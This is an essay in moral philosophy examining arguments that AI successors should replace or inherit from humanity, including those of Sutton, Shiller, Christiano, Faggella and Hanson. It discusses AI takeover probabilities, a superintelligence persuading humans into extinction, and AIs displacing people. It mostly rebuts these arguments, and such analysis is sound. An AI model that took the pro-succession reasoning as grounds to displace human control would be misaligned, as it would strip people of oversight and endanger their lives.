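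Hendrycks, Kulveit and their colleagues describe what competition will do if nobody restrains it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, attached a similar condition to his forecast in November 2026. He said that if nobody intervened and laboratories built as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. But Geoffrey Hinton, who passed on the warning, said he would repeat it to a group of government leaders, which suggests he thinks they can do something about it.

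Some AI companies have begun to say they should slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed. According to OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra*, the company had already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th.

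These pauses lasted weeks and followed alarming incidents, so they hardly show that anyone could hold back superintelligence for a century. Governments may not help either. The Associated Press reported that by the end of September Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Still, a company that stopped for two weeks could stop for longer if its rivals did too, and the largest companies are few enough to negotiate. Rifat reports that people at Sutton's Toronto session agreed that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter.

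Even if slowing down only postponed the succession, losing control in five hundred years rather than five would make a large difference to the people alive now. A delay would also give them time to learn how to build better successors, or to decide that they do not want any.

### From "will" to "should"

Suppose the forecast is right. Sutton (2026) goes from that forecast to a recommendation in a single sentence of *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk he gave in February. He writes that one can see AI as the next big step for the universe, and an inevitable one, "in which case it should be embraced".

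The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Factual premises alone cannot logically yield a conclusion about what we should do. An argument like Sutton's needs a further premise, such as "we should embrace whatever is inevitable".

The premise that inevitability makes something right looks weak when we apply it to other cases. Death is inevitable too, and few of us embrace it. A reader of the Jezos notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about where her nutrients will go, that gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

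*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes the same leap from physics to what people should do. It asks whether anyone should halt the growth of computing and answers with "an unequivocal no", because such growth is among the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". But this advice is needed only if people can halt the growth. In that case no physical law compels it, and they need some other reason to let it continue.

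In 1893, Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, addressed an earlier version of this mistake, made by contemporaries who took evolution as a guide to morals. He argued that society's ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not imitating it.

Hume's point does not prove that succession would be bad. Someone could accept his point and still argue that succession would be good because the machines would be happier or wiser than we are, but that argument does not depend on succession being inevitable.

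Most philosophers accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if nobody can prevent succession, nobody does wrong by failing to prevent it. But inevitability would not excuse the people who bring succession about, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse murder.

Sutton gave Patel another reason to give up control of the future. He thinks humanity has a poor record, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that someone unhappy with the tsar would still want to know which kind of change was coming. Building a superintelligence also shapes the future for everyone, so Sutton's objection to aggression applies at least as strongly to the builders. His wish that change be voluntary is more appealing, but like Moravec's claim that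 nobody would be forced, it is hard to reconcile with the view that succession is inevitable.

### Preparing for what cannot be stopped

A more modest claim is that if we cannot prevent succession, we should prepare for it by trying to get decent successors and a tolerable life for the humans who remain. Preparing for succession does not require approving of it.

Whether this is wise depends on how sure we are that resistance would fail. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, succession by good successors is worth 40, and succession by bad ones is worth 0. People who only prepare cannot prevent succession, but they give it a 50% chance of being good. People who only resist have a chance *s* of preventing it, and if they fail, there is only a 10% chance that the successors are good. The expected values are

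preparing: 0.5 × 40 = 20

resisting: *s* × 100 + (1 − *s*) × 0.1 × 40 = 4 + 96*s*

If resistance is hopeless, preparing scores 20 and resisting scores 4. But resisting is better once *s* exceeds one in six. For someone who thinks good successors would be worth as much as a human future, the threshold rises to 44%. The numbers are invented, and people can both prepare and resist, but the example shows why it matters whether succession is inevitable or merely likely. Someone who treats an 80% chance of succession as a certainty could give up an effort worth making.

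The hurricane comparison also works only if preparing does not make the event more likely, just as boarding up windows does not affect the weather. Research on alignment, or on pensions for people whom machines put out of work, mostly meets this condition. A company that builds superintelligence first, to keep someone worse from doing so, may fail it, because the company helps cause what it is preparing for and gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

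Teslo's November 2026 essay quotes an AI developer who described superintelligence as something "which we cannot stop at this point". She thought he sounded resigned, as if someone else had already decided what would become of humanity. She found this way of thinking common in San Francisco, where many people regarded a "handover" to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She had lived there for only three weeks, so we can't tell from her account how many developers feel this way. But she shows that a person can help build humanity's successor without believing any of the arguments for welcoming it.

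The developer is probably right that he could not stop superintelligence by resigning, because his employer would replace him. Nearly everyone at every laboratory could say the same, and each would be right about resigning alone. But together they are the people doing the work, so they might be able to stop it if they acted together. If they all keep working because they believe nobody can stop it, their forecast will look accurate even if they could have stopped it.

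Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity plays in this. Developers who believe the outcome is already fixed have little reason to seek that consent.

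## Would better minds justify replacing humans?

If succession is not inevitable, its supporters need a reason to choose it. In the *Bioethics* article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should arrange our own extinction because the beings who came after us could have much better lives. His argument does not depend on evolution or physics.

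### Shiller's argument

Shiller starts by assuming that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to love or to enjoy a theorem. Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and engineers would not have to copy them.

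He then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we ought to accept a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even when our choice changes who comes to exist.

The last clause deals with the nonidentity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Someone born into an overheated world in 2150 cannot say that our emissions made her worse off, because without them she would never have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller argues that anyone who condemns making the future worse in such cases should also favour making it better. The idea that harming is worse than failing to help does not apply here, because we neither harm nor help any particular future person. We only choose between a group with more well-being and a group with less.

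The argument then runs:

1. Human lives fall well short of the best lives possible.
2. We will be able to design artificial beings whose lives come much closer.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on these beings.
4. Humanity could die out gradually at little cost to the people alive at the time.
5. So we should let it die out and leave the resources to our replacements.

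Shiller rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation could be smaller than the last. He would not stop anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether we would do anything wrong by refusing to replace ourselves. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible as his own thesis that we should also replace all the other animals on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much.

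An extinction that depends on everyone's agreement may never happen, but these limits do protect Shiller from the charge that he is defending murder.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and failure give our lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial lives whatever amount of struggle is best, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount already. We don't teach children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. The second objection is that we could perfect human beings instead. He thinks that it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that were never designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and that we could keep "a token number"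 of humans in small communities.

The first reply works only because Shiller assumes that engineers can build any kind of mind they like. The second seems too confident. Many humans are glad to be alive, but nobody has yet designed a mind whose life is good, so we know much more about how to produce a decent human life than a decent artificial one.

Shiller admits that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. They could also hold that something about us is irreplaceable, or that we owe future generations very little. He calls doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, especially about whether we could know we had made one. But he warns that this doubt doesn't answer the moral question, so a sceptic who relied on it would have no objection left if science removed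 it.

### The published replies

Philosophers seem to have published few direct replies to Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. PhilArchive lists only one article that cites it, by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns in *The Monist* in 2024, though such lists are often incomplete. She argues that people who discuss the extinction of humanity disagree about what humanity is, and that whether we should prevent its extinction often depends on the answer. Shiller's proposal would end humanity if humanity is a biological species, but might not if humanity is whoever reasons, loves and makes art.

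Crealectics' short blog post *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) objects that humans have been making themselves artificial since they invented language and writing. This is true, but writing improved the lives of people who went on existing, so it is not a precedent for replacing them.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose a more cautious version. They suggest that if Earth became uninhabitable for carbon-based life, we might create silicon successors that think and behave like humans. Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) argues that it would be more helpful to try to avoid extinction. In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça reply that this is compatible with their approach, because human life is full of value. Their successors are a backup in case humanity is lost, which even someone who rejects Shiller's argument could want.

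### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50, or 100 billion digital minds, each with a welfare of 60. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. The humans' total welfare is 10 billion × 50 = 500 billion, and the digital minds' is 100 billion × 60 = 6,000 billion, which is 12 times as much.

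Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. A simple way to express this is to take the square root of each individual's welfare before adding. The total is then 10 billion × √50, or about 71 billion, for the humans and 100 billion × √60, or about 775 billion, for the digital minds. Giving priority to the worse off does not protect humans from replacement by happier digital minds, because replacement leaves no humans behind to be worse off.

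These figures assume that the digital minds are conscious. If they are not, their welfare is zero. With a probability *p* that they are conscious, replacement breaks even on the total view when

*p* × 6,000 = 500, so *p* = 8.3%.

| View | Humans | Digital minds | Probability of consciousness at which replacement breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 6,000 billion | About 8% |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 71 billion | 775 billion | About 9% |
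| Average | 50 | 60 | About 83% |

(The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per head. Its last figure treats a world with no conscious minds as worth zero.)

Most of the difference comes from the number of minds. If each digital mind had a welfare of only 6, the total would still be 600 billion, more than the human total, and the prioritarian sum would favour them too. So on these views the successors do not have to be better than us, as long as each takes few enough resources to run. Shiller avoids this result by requiring that their lives be significantly better.

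In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gets so much happiness out of resources that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. He meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. With digital minds, people might actually build a utility monster, and many readers will react to the table as Nozick did, by rejecting the theories that produce it.

By the same argument, the minds at 60 would have to make way once someone designed a mind with a welfare of 70. Hendrycks (2026) observes in *Eigenism* that an AI with a fully impartial outlook would willingly be replaced by any system that generated slightly more well-being. He proposes that agents should instead weight each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to them. In the example, humans would keep the human world if they gave digital minds less than a twelfth of the weight they gave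 one another, though this leaves open whether such partiality is permissible.

### Betting on consciousness

A threshold of 8% is surprisingly low. On the total view, someone who thinks the digital minds are 90% likely to feel nothing should still replace humanity with them, since 10% of 6,000 billion is 600 billion. By her own estimate, she would have a 90% chance of producing Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children".

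The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the new minds would suffer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are conscious, and that if they are, there is a 55% chance that their welfare is 60 and a 45% chance that it is −60. The expected total is then 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.45) × 6,000 billion = 300 billion, which is less than the total for humans.

It also leaves out the option of waiting. If a digital civilisation would last a million years, using the first century to find out whether its members could feel anything would lose about 0.01% of its value. Replacement might be impossible to undo, so even someone who accepts the total view has a strong reason to delay.

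We can't determine from the evidence whether the chance that AI is conscious is above or below 8%. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that existing language models were conscious at under 10%, and the chance of conscious systems within a decade at 20% or more. That year Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with a list of features taken from scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. AI systems have since become far more capable, but their reports of feelings are weak evidence, because they learned to talk from people describing their own. Hendrycks cites 2026 research by Ren and colleagues in which AI systems distinguish states that are better for them from worse ones and act to avoid the worse. The researchers call this functional well-being, and a system could have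 it without experiencing anything. Shiller argues that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, a mind assembled from them in the right structure would act as we do, and we would feel considerable pressure to think that it also felt as we do. This argument is stronger for a future copy of the brain than for today's AI systems, which work quite differently.

### Better for whom?

In the table, the welfare of the digital minds counts as a reason to create them. On a person-affecting view it does not, but such a view gives us no reason to create more humans either. If humanity died out by choice, a person-affecting view would not favour the human world over the digital one.

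The two worlds can't be equally good either, so on this view they cannot be ranked. Suppose they were equally good, and we then raised the welfare of the digital minds from 60 to 70. That would make the digital world better, since it would be better for the minds in it. It would then be better than the human world, even though nobody who was going to exist anyway had gained.

Resisting Shiller this way has a serious drawback, because on the same view a future of flourishing humans would be no better than a future of different humans who were barely content. It would then be hard to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate. A weaker version treats harm to particular people as one consideration among several. This gives grounds to condemn ruining the climate, but it also means that the 6,000 billion count again.

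In a 2025 article for bioethicists, Torres similarly distinguishes going extinct, a process that may involve a great deal of suffering and early death, from being extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. On further-loss views, something of value also disappears with us. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we did not exist, though most reject killing people to bring this about.

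Torres holds a qualified equivalence view, on which a violent takeover by AI would be appalling. The last people might also suffer in a way that the victims of other disasters do not, since nobody could comfort them by saying that it was not the end of the world. In reply to a similar worry, Shiller says that the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company.

Extinction by persuasion is harder to judge. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children. Torres thinks people with equivalence views would presumably have no objection if its arguments were good and it coerced nobody. But humans would find it difficult to tell a good argument from a clever one made by a mind far better at persuasion than they were.

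People who hold further-loss views have to say what would be lost. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, because it would prevent so much happiness. He could drop this objection if digital minds supplied the happiness. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raises a concern that digital minds would find harder to meet. He argues that to value something is partly to want it to last, so people who value singing, dancing, jokes and friendship have reason to regret a future without them.

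Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making artificial offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This may be a good reason to create them, but it doesn't require replacing humans.

Some people who say they want to prevent human extinction might not object to replacement. Torres points out that Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used "human" to include non-biological descendants with comparable moral status. Under definitions like these, an AI could kill all of us without causing human extinction. The killing would be no less bad, as Torres acknowledges, but two people who both oppose extinction can still disagree about whether our species should survive.

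### Is there room for both?

Shiller writes as if humans and artificial minds had to share one planet. If the minds could use resources from the rest of the solar system or beyond, keeping humans would take only a small share of the resources available.

Suppose that the available resources are 1,000 times what 10 billion humans use. If digital minds got everything, their total welfare would be 6,000,000 billion. If humans kept their thousandth, the total would be

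(999 × 6,000 billion) + 500 billion = 5,994,500 billion,

which is about 0.09% less. Even if human lives were worth nothing, the loss would be only 0.1%.

This seems a good reply to anyone who gives some weight to consent, to variety or to the possibility that their moral theory is mistaken. It does not work against someone who only wants the largest total. Keeping us would mean giving up 5,500 billion, which is 11 times the value of all our lives, and she would want that as well. For her, the break-even probability for taking the last thousandth is still 8%.

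Philosophers have also looked for a theory that counts only welfare and still favors keeping some humans. One proposal, group prioritarianism, adds up the welfare of each group and gives extra weight to groups that have less. If we take the square root of each group's total, the best division in the original one-planet example gives humans one thirteenth of the resources. That would support about 770 million humans and 92 billion digital minds. If we use logarithms instead, each group gets half the resources.

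The result depends heavily on how we divide minds into groups. If every individual is a separate group, the theory is ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form one group, it is close to the total view. Either way, it again favors replacing humans. The theory can also recommend adding one moderately happy person to a tiny, fortunate group instead of doubling the welfare of an enormous group whose lives are barely worth living. It shows that a person who cares only about welfare can consistently oppose replacement, but probably only people who already want to save humanity would adopt it.

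Coexistence would also bring obligations. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to keep them from threatening us without mistreating them. This is a reason for caution about creating such systems at all, and it doesn't support letting them replace us.

### Christiano's good successors

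Shiller lets the designers choose what their creations will be like. In a 2018 essay, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano asked the harder question of how we should feel about AIs that spread through the universe and achieve goals of their own that we don't share.

Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth at least that much. He tentatively guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover about 25% of the expected value we would lose by building unaligned AI. He added that with more thought he might lower the figure to 0 or raise it above 90%.

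He considered this a plausible "plan B" for when alignment fails. Few people had worked on it, and unlike most moral questions, we cannot postpone it until after we build powerful AI. He guessed that it might be the most important question in moral philosophy.

Christiano gave an example, which he called implausible, in which we simulate Earth until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. Shortly before it reached our level of maturity, we would show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would run on computers, so they would think much faster than we do and ecological disasters would not threaten them. We could first check that they were decent by seeing whether they would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated. This follows the golden rule, because if we were the simulated civilisation, we would want our simulators to take the same risk.

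Commenters found several problems. A civilisation that handed control to just anyone would be a poor choice, so we would have to check whether it carried out similar checks, and so on. Predicting what aliens would do might be as hard as alignment. One reader objected that the example seems attractive only because we expect creatures who evolved on a copy of Earth to have values like ours, in which case they are not really unaligned. (Rerunning evolution would also mean repeating hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering, if the simulated animals could feel.)

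In the discussion, Christiano said that an AI's preferences seemed to him far more important than its experiences, because a successor would decide what else existed. If the things it wanted happened to be conscious, he did not expect much value to result, because nobody would be trying to make their lives good. His argument is a serious problem for the view that consciousness is enough to make an AI a worthy heir.

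*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic. It suggests that pessimists often picture a stereotypical AI that wants only paperclips or has more or less random goals, and it cites a Twitter poll in which this image seemed to influence many effective altruists. AIs that learn from human writing might have much more familiar concerns. But a poll can show only why people hold a belief, which may still be correct. A commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay about Christiano's, proposed looking for AIs that consider the interests of all sentient beings, then wondered whether even this was too human-centred.

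### Faggella's potentia and the plastic forest

Daniel Faggella, who has organised a symposium on the subject, goes further than Christiano, who treats successors as a plan B. Faggella's "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It must be conscious, and it must keep expanding its abilities and exploring what is possible.

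He calls what it expands "potentia", meaning all the powers that help living things persist. Claws, eyes and language are examples, but he thinks most such powers are still beyond our imagination. Human happiness and love seem very small to him compared with these powers. He mocks the hope that humans will stay in charge for ever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

The first criterion rules out George Eliot's unconscious machines. The second is less reassuring, since tyrants and viruses also acquire new powers. A conscious AI that never stopped inventing new ways to make paperclips would seem to meet both.

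Rudolf Laine objects to this whole way of thinking with a parable. You are walking in a forest, and a "forest successionist" tells you he could build a much better one out of plastic plants and drones. You say you prefer real plants. He asks what you like about them, and you mention that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. He offers plastic plants that do more of each, and accuses you of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". Laine thinks something has gone wrong, even though you cannot give a complete list of what makes the forest good. He expects that listing what makes happiness or love good would be even harder.

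He then considers what happens when people choose a single measure of value and maximize it. On a standard mathematical definition, complexity is greatest in random noise. Entropy is greatest when everything is a thin cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is greatest when everything is frozen and still. Laine suspects that "intelligence" avoids a similar result only because nobody has defined it precisely, and that Faggella coined a new word to get around the same problem. He also complains that Faggella's essay on AI romantic partners, which recommends ones that inspire men to focus and work harder, leaves out love for another person.

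One good reply from Laine's readers was that real forests can be improved. Less than 1% of the original forest on the East Coast of the United States survives, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. This reader would welcome a forest with enormous climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no ticks, though not in place of every existing forest. The plastic forest is a bad idea because plastic plants are worse than real ones, but that doesn't show that nothing could be better than real plants.

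The same reader argued that a successionist need not maximise anything. In 50 years, someone might know a compassionate, wise and poetic AI and simply prefer it as a descendant to any child of her own. Another reader thought Laine was wrong to read Faggella's potentia as a quantity to maximise. In this reader's view, Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, and the answer could include curiosity, openness and respect for individuals.

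These replies rebut the charge that successionism must end in noise or gas. But if potentia includes respect for individuals, a process that pushed aside billions of people who wanted to stay would fail by its own standard.

Laine's objection is more damaging to the figure of 60 in the worked example. If welfare means something simple, such as pleasure, engineers might be able to mass-produce it, but they could leave out nearly everything else we care about, as in Yudkowsky's example of the best experience repeated forever. Shiller avoids this by counting love, insight, achievement and a suitable amount of failure as parts of a good life. But that makes it much harder to believe his assumption that we could design such lives relatively easily, or that we could tell whether we had succeeded before the last humans were gone.

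## Are AI systems our children, and is preferring humans a prejudice?

Someone who distrusts calculations about well-being may still welcome AI successors because she regards them as humanity's children. Parents don't usually ask whether their children will have better lives than theirs before leaving them their property, so if AIs are our children, it may seem natural to let them inherit the future. Even if they are not, people who want the future to belong to humans face the accusation that they favour their own species for no better reason than a racist has for favouring his own race.

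### Hanson's descendants

Moravec used the comparison with children mostly to reassure people. The economist Robin Hanson uses it to argue that people who fear AI are making a mistake. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he claims that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that it makes no sense to fear them as if they were invading aliens. His reasoning runs:

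1. Your "genes", in the sense that matters, are whatever parts of you shape your own behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not in DNA.
3. We are giving AIs our culture, including laughter, friendship, music, markets and law, and they will tend to pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
4. So AIs will carry on our genes, and they are our descendants.
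5. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones, so fighting AIs would be an evolutionary mistake.

Simple arithmetic supports his argument. A child gets half her DNA from each parent. On average, a grandchild gets a quarter from each grandparent, and a descendant ten generations on gets (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousandth, from any one ancestor in the first generation. Ten generations is roughly 300 years, so a person who cares how her family will be doing then can hardly be caring about her own DNA.

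Hanson's definition of "genes" is harder to accept. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a reply on a blog about cultural evolution, points out that a person carries several lines of inheritance, including DNA, ideas and gut bacteria. By Hanson's definition, the bacteria we excrete might count as our descendants. AIs would continue the line of ideas, but the line of DNA might end. People who object to that are not confused about evolution, because one of their lineages really would be losing to another. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson calls DNA a temporary way of encoding inheritance. Readers responded that people love particular human beings and rarely care about descendants as such.

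Even if Hanson may use the word as he likes, natural selection is not a moral authority, and millions of people act against it by using contraception. He needs the further claim that we should side with whoever inherits our culture. Teachers and adoptive parents care about people who inherit their culture and not their DNA, but an enemy can inherit a culture too. Rome absorbed much of Greek culture and passed it on for centuries, but that would have given the people of Corinth little reason to side with the Romans who sacked their city in 146 BC.

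Hanson also compares opponents of AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth, in case the inhabitants of space one day outnumbered and killed those who stayed behind. He thinks we cannot have evolved a general hostility towards such descendants, since nobody lives in space yet. He may be right about that, but we can be careful about whom we create without being hostile to them. If there were a 10% chance that the settlers' grandchildren would come back and kill everyone, most people would want to deal with that risk before the launch.

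### Would our grandchildren be any safer?

Hanson's better argument is that our human descendants would frighten us too. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that humans can adapt to very different cultures, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's rate, 30 years would bring as much cultural change as 1,500 years would bring now. Parents might then find their children's values at least as foreign as someone from the sixth century would find ours.

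Nobody proposes to ban children for that reason, so Hanson concludes that people who fear unaligned AIs, but not unaligned grandchildren, are treating similar cases differently. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), also in Quillette, he calls this "othering", or singling out a group for suspicion or exclusion because it seems different from us.

How closely AI systems resemble our children depends partly on how much human values can change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents an exchange in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people change their methods and customs a lot but keep some core values, such as experiencing happiness, perhaps because they are a particular kind of animal. An AI might have any values at all. Hanson replies that the ancients did not care much about happiness compared with us. But the most famous ancient Greek work of ethics is about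 *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", although it has more to do with living well than with feeling cheerful. Human values have varied enormously, but we know of no society in which people generally did not mind pain and felt nothing for their children.

A commenter on *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* pointed out a plainer difference. The young often disagree with the old, but they don't usually have both the means and the desire to exterminate them. Hanson asks people who rely on this difference how sure they are that it would still hold if change were much faster. History is fairly reassuring, since revolutionaries have killed people for their class, faith or nationality but hardly ever for being old.

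Hanson observes that working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property, and that the main things stopping them are the law and the fear that they would be next. He doubts that affection is what protects the old. He expects the law to restrain AIs too, partly because people will design them to think roughly like humans so they can fill jobs made for humans.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks this is too hasty. An AI might fit smoothly into the economy without sharing our values, just as a swindler can hold a job at a bank. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting humans would still work if AIs held most of the hard power. Police officers and soldiers have parents and expect to grow old, which gives them reasons to protect pensioners that an AI lacks. A commenter on the essay defends Hanson by pointing out that AIs may never unite against us, just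 as clever people have never formed an army against everyone else. This makes a planned uprising less likely, but humans could still lose out gradually if many separate AIs each had a little less use for them.

Carlsmith's other objection is that the argument about changing values supports a conclusion Hanson does not want. If even our human descendants will come to want things that would horrify us on careful reflection, anyone who cares about the future has reason to take more care over what those descendants value, and no reason to worry less about AI. Hanson can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not stop us from becoming so different from them. But any beings would be glad of whatever produced them, even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible.

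A better test is whether the Greeks would be pleased with us if they understood us fully. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have had reason to welcome its abolition. Hanson cannot easily use this answer because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people will value, and he thinks Hanson is right to raise the issue.

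More recently, Hanson has sounded less relaxed about cultural change. On Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, he warned that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace our present world order. The two views are consistent if he judges a culture by whether it lasts, though his listeners may want more than that from a descendant.

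### Where the comparison breaks down

Language models seem to strengthen the claim that AI systems are our children, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, a model that has learned from our jokes, prayers and quarrels has inherited something of our spirit. But to predict what people write, it has to learn how torturers write as well as how nurses do. We can't infer from its ability to write in both voices which of them, if either, guides what it does, just as we can't infer from an actor's performance as a loving father how he treats his own children.

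Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the claim that knowing the process that shaped a mind does little to help you predict what it will want in new circumstances. As he states it, the claim covers evolution as well as training, so our remote descendants would be unpredictable too. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks evolution guarantees good values. But we know roughly how children turn out, because billions have grown up with brains much like their parents', and we have no comparable experience with machines cleverer than we are.

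People who call AIs our children also tend to overlook the duties of parents. Parents may not own their children, rent them out by the hour or delete them when a better version comes out. Carlsmith notes that today's AI training raises much more serious worries about brainwashing than choosing which people to create does. So if AIs are our children, companies should start by treating them far better. Hanson, who is more consistent about this than most, thinks it would be a mistake to enslave AIs that might resent it. He also thinks freeing them would cost little, because AIs are so easy to multiply that their wages would stay near subsistence.

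It is also unclear who the parents are. A few companies build the most capable AIs, and most other people have contributed at most some writing, usually without anyone asking them. A couple who have a baby do not oblige their neighbours to leave it the street. Similarly, builders who want AI heirs could leave them their own property, but that would not commit anyone else to doing the same.

The comparison between AIs and children is weakest on what happens to the parents. Children usually take over slowly, over decades when both generations are alive, and they don't cause their parents' deaths. If humanity dwindled at its own pace and left AIs behind, the resemblance would be reasonably close. An AI that displaced living people would be more like a son who kills his father to get the farm, and being family doesn't excuse the son.

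Still, adoption shows that people can love a child who shares none of their recent ancestry, and some people may come to love an AI in the same way. That would be a good reason to protect it, but parents who love their children do not normally give them the power to decide whether the parents live.

### What the charge of speciesism needs

Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for worrying about what digital minds might do. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer uses it to mean a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. He argues that similar interests deserve equal consideration, so a given amount of pain matters as much in a pig as in a person.

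Singer's principle still allows some lives to be more valuable than others. He thinks killing a person, meaning a self-aware being that understands itself as existing over time, is more serious than killing an animal without that understanding. The difference depends on the individual's mental life, so a member of any species could in principle be a person. Most humans are persons in this sense, so the principle protects them and AIs equally from each other.

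Page's charge succeeds only if digital minds have interests and Musk gives those interests less weight than similar human ones merely because the minds are not human. Fearing that digital minds might be dangerous does not discount their interests in this way, since a person can fear a human army without being prejudiced against anybody. Musk's reported answer that he was "pro-human" comes closer to admitting a bias, but a person can like humanity without thinking that other beings' pain counts for less. The charge also fits Yudkowsky and his allies poorly. Carlsmith points out that they are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and do not mind that AIs run on silicon.

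Impartiality between species does not by itself justify replacing humans with AIs. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarianism demands "species impartiality" and could therefore recommend the replacement. But utilitarianism could recommend this only if it also aims to maximize total well-being, as total utilitarians believe it should. Someone who gives every being's interests equal weight, but thinks it is wrong to kill one being to make room for two happier ones, would condemn the replacement.

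Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Should The Future Be Human?", a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. At first he thought Page and Musk simply had different values, but then he found he could agree with either, depending on what the AIs were like. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and philosophy, make art we could not understand and remember us fondly. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips, including the records of human history. He would want our successors to be conscious, separate individuals who care about things like art and science for their own sake.

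Alexander doubts that people could escape the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a chess program working together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any advantage cyborgs have over AI alone to be brief too, and thinks it will end before anyone can build them.

Alexander then supposes that the AIs would meet all his conditions, and finds that he still objects to their replacing us. He imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill us and take our resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He bases his objection on the rights to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to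 accept AI successors that did not want to replace us by force.

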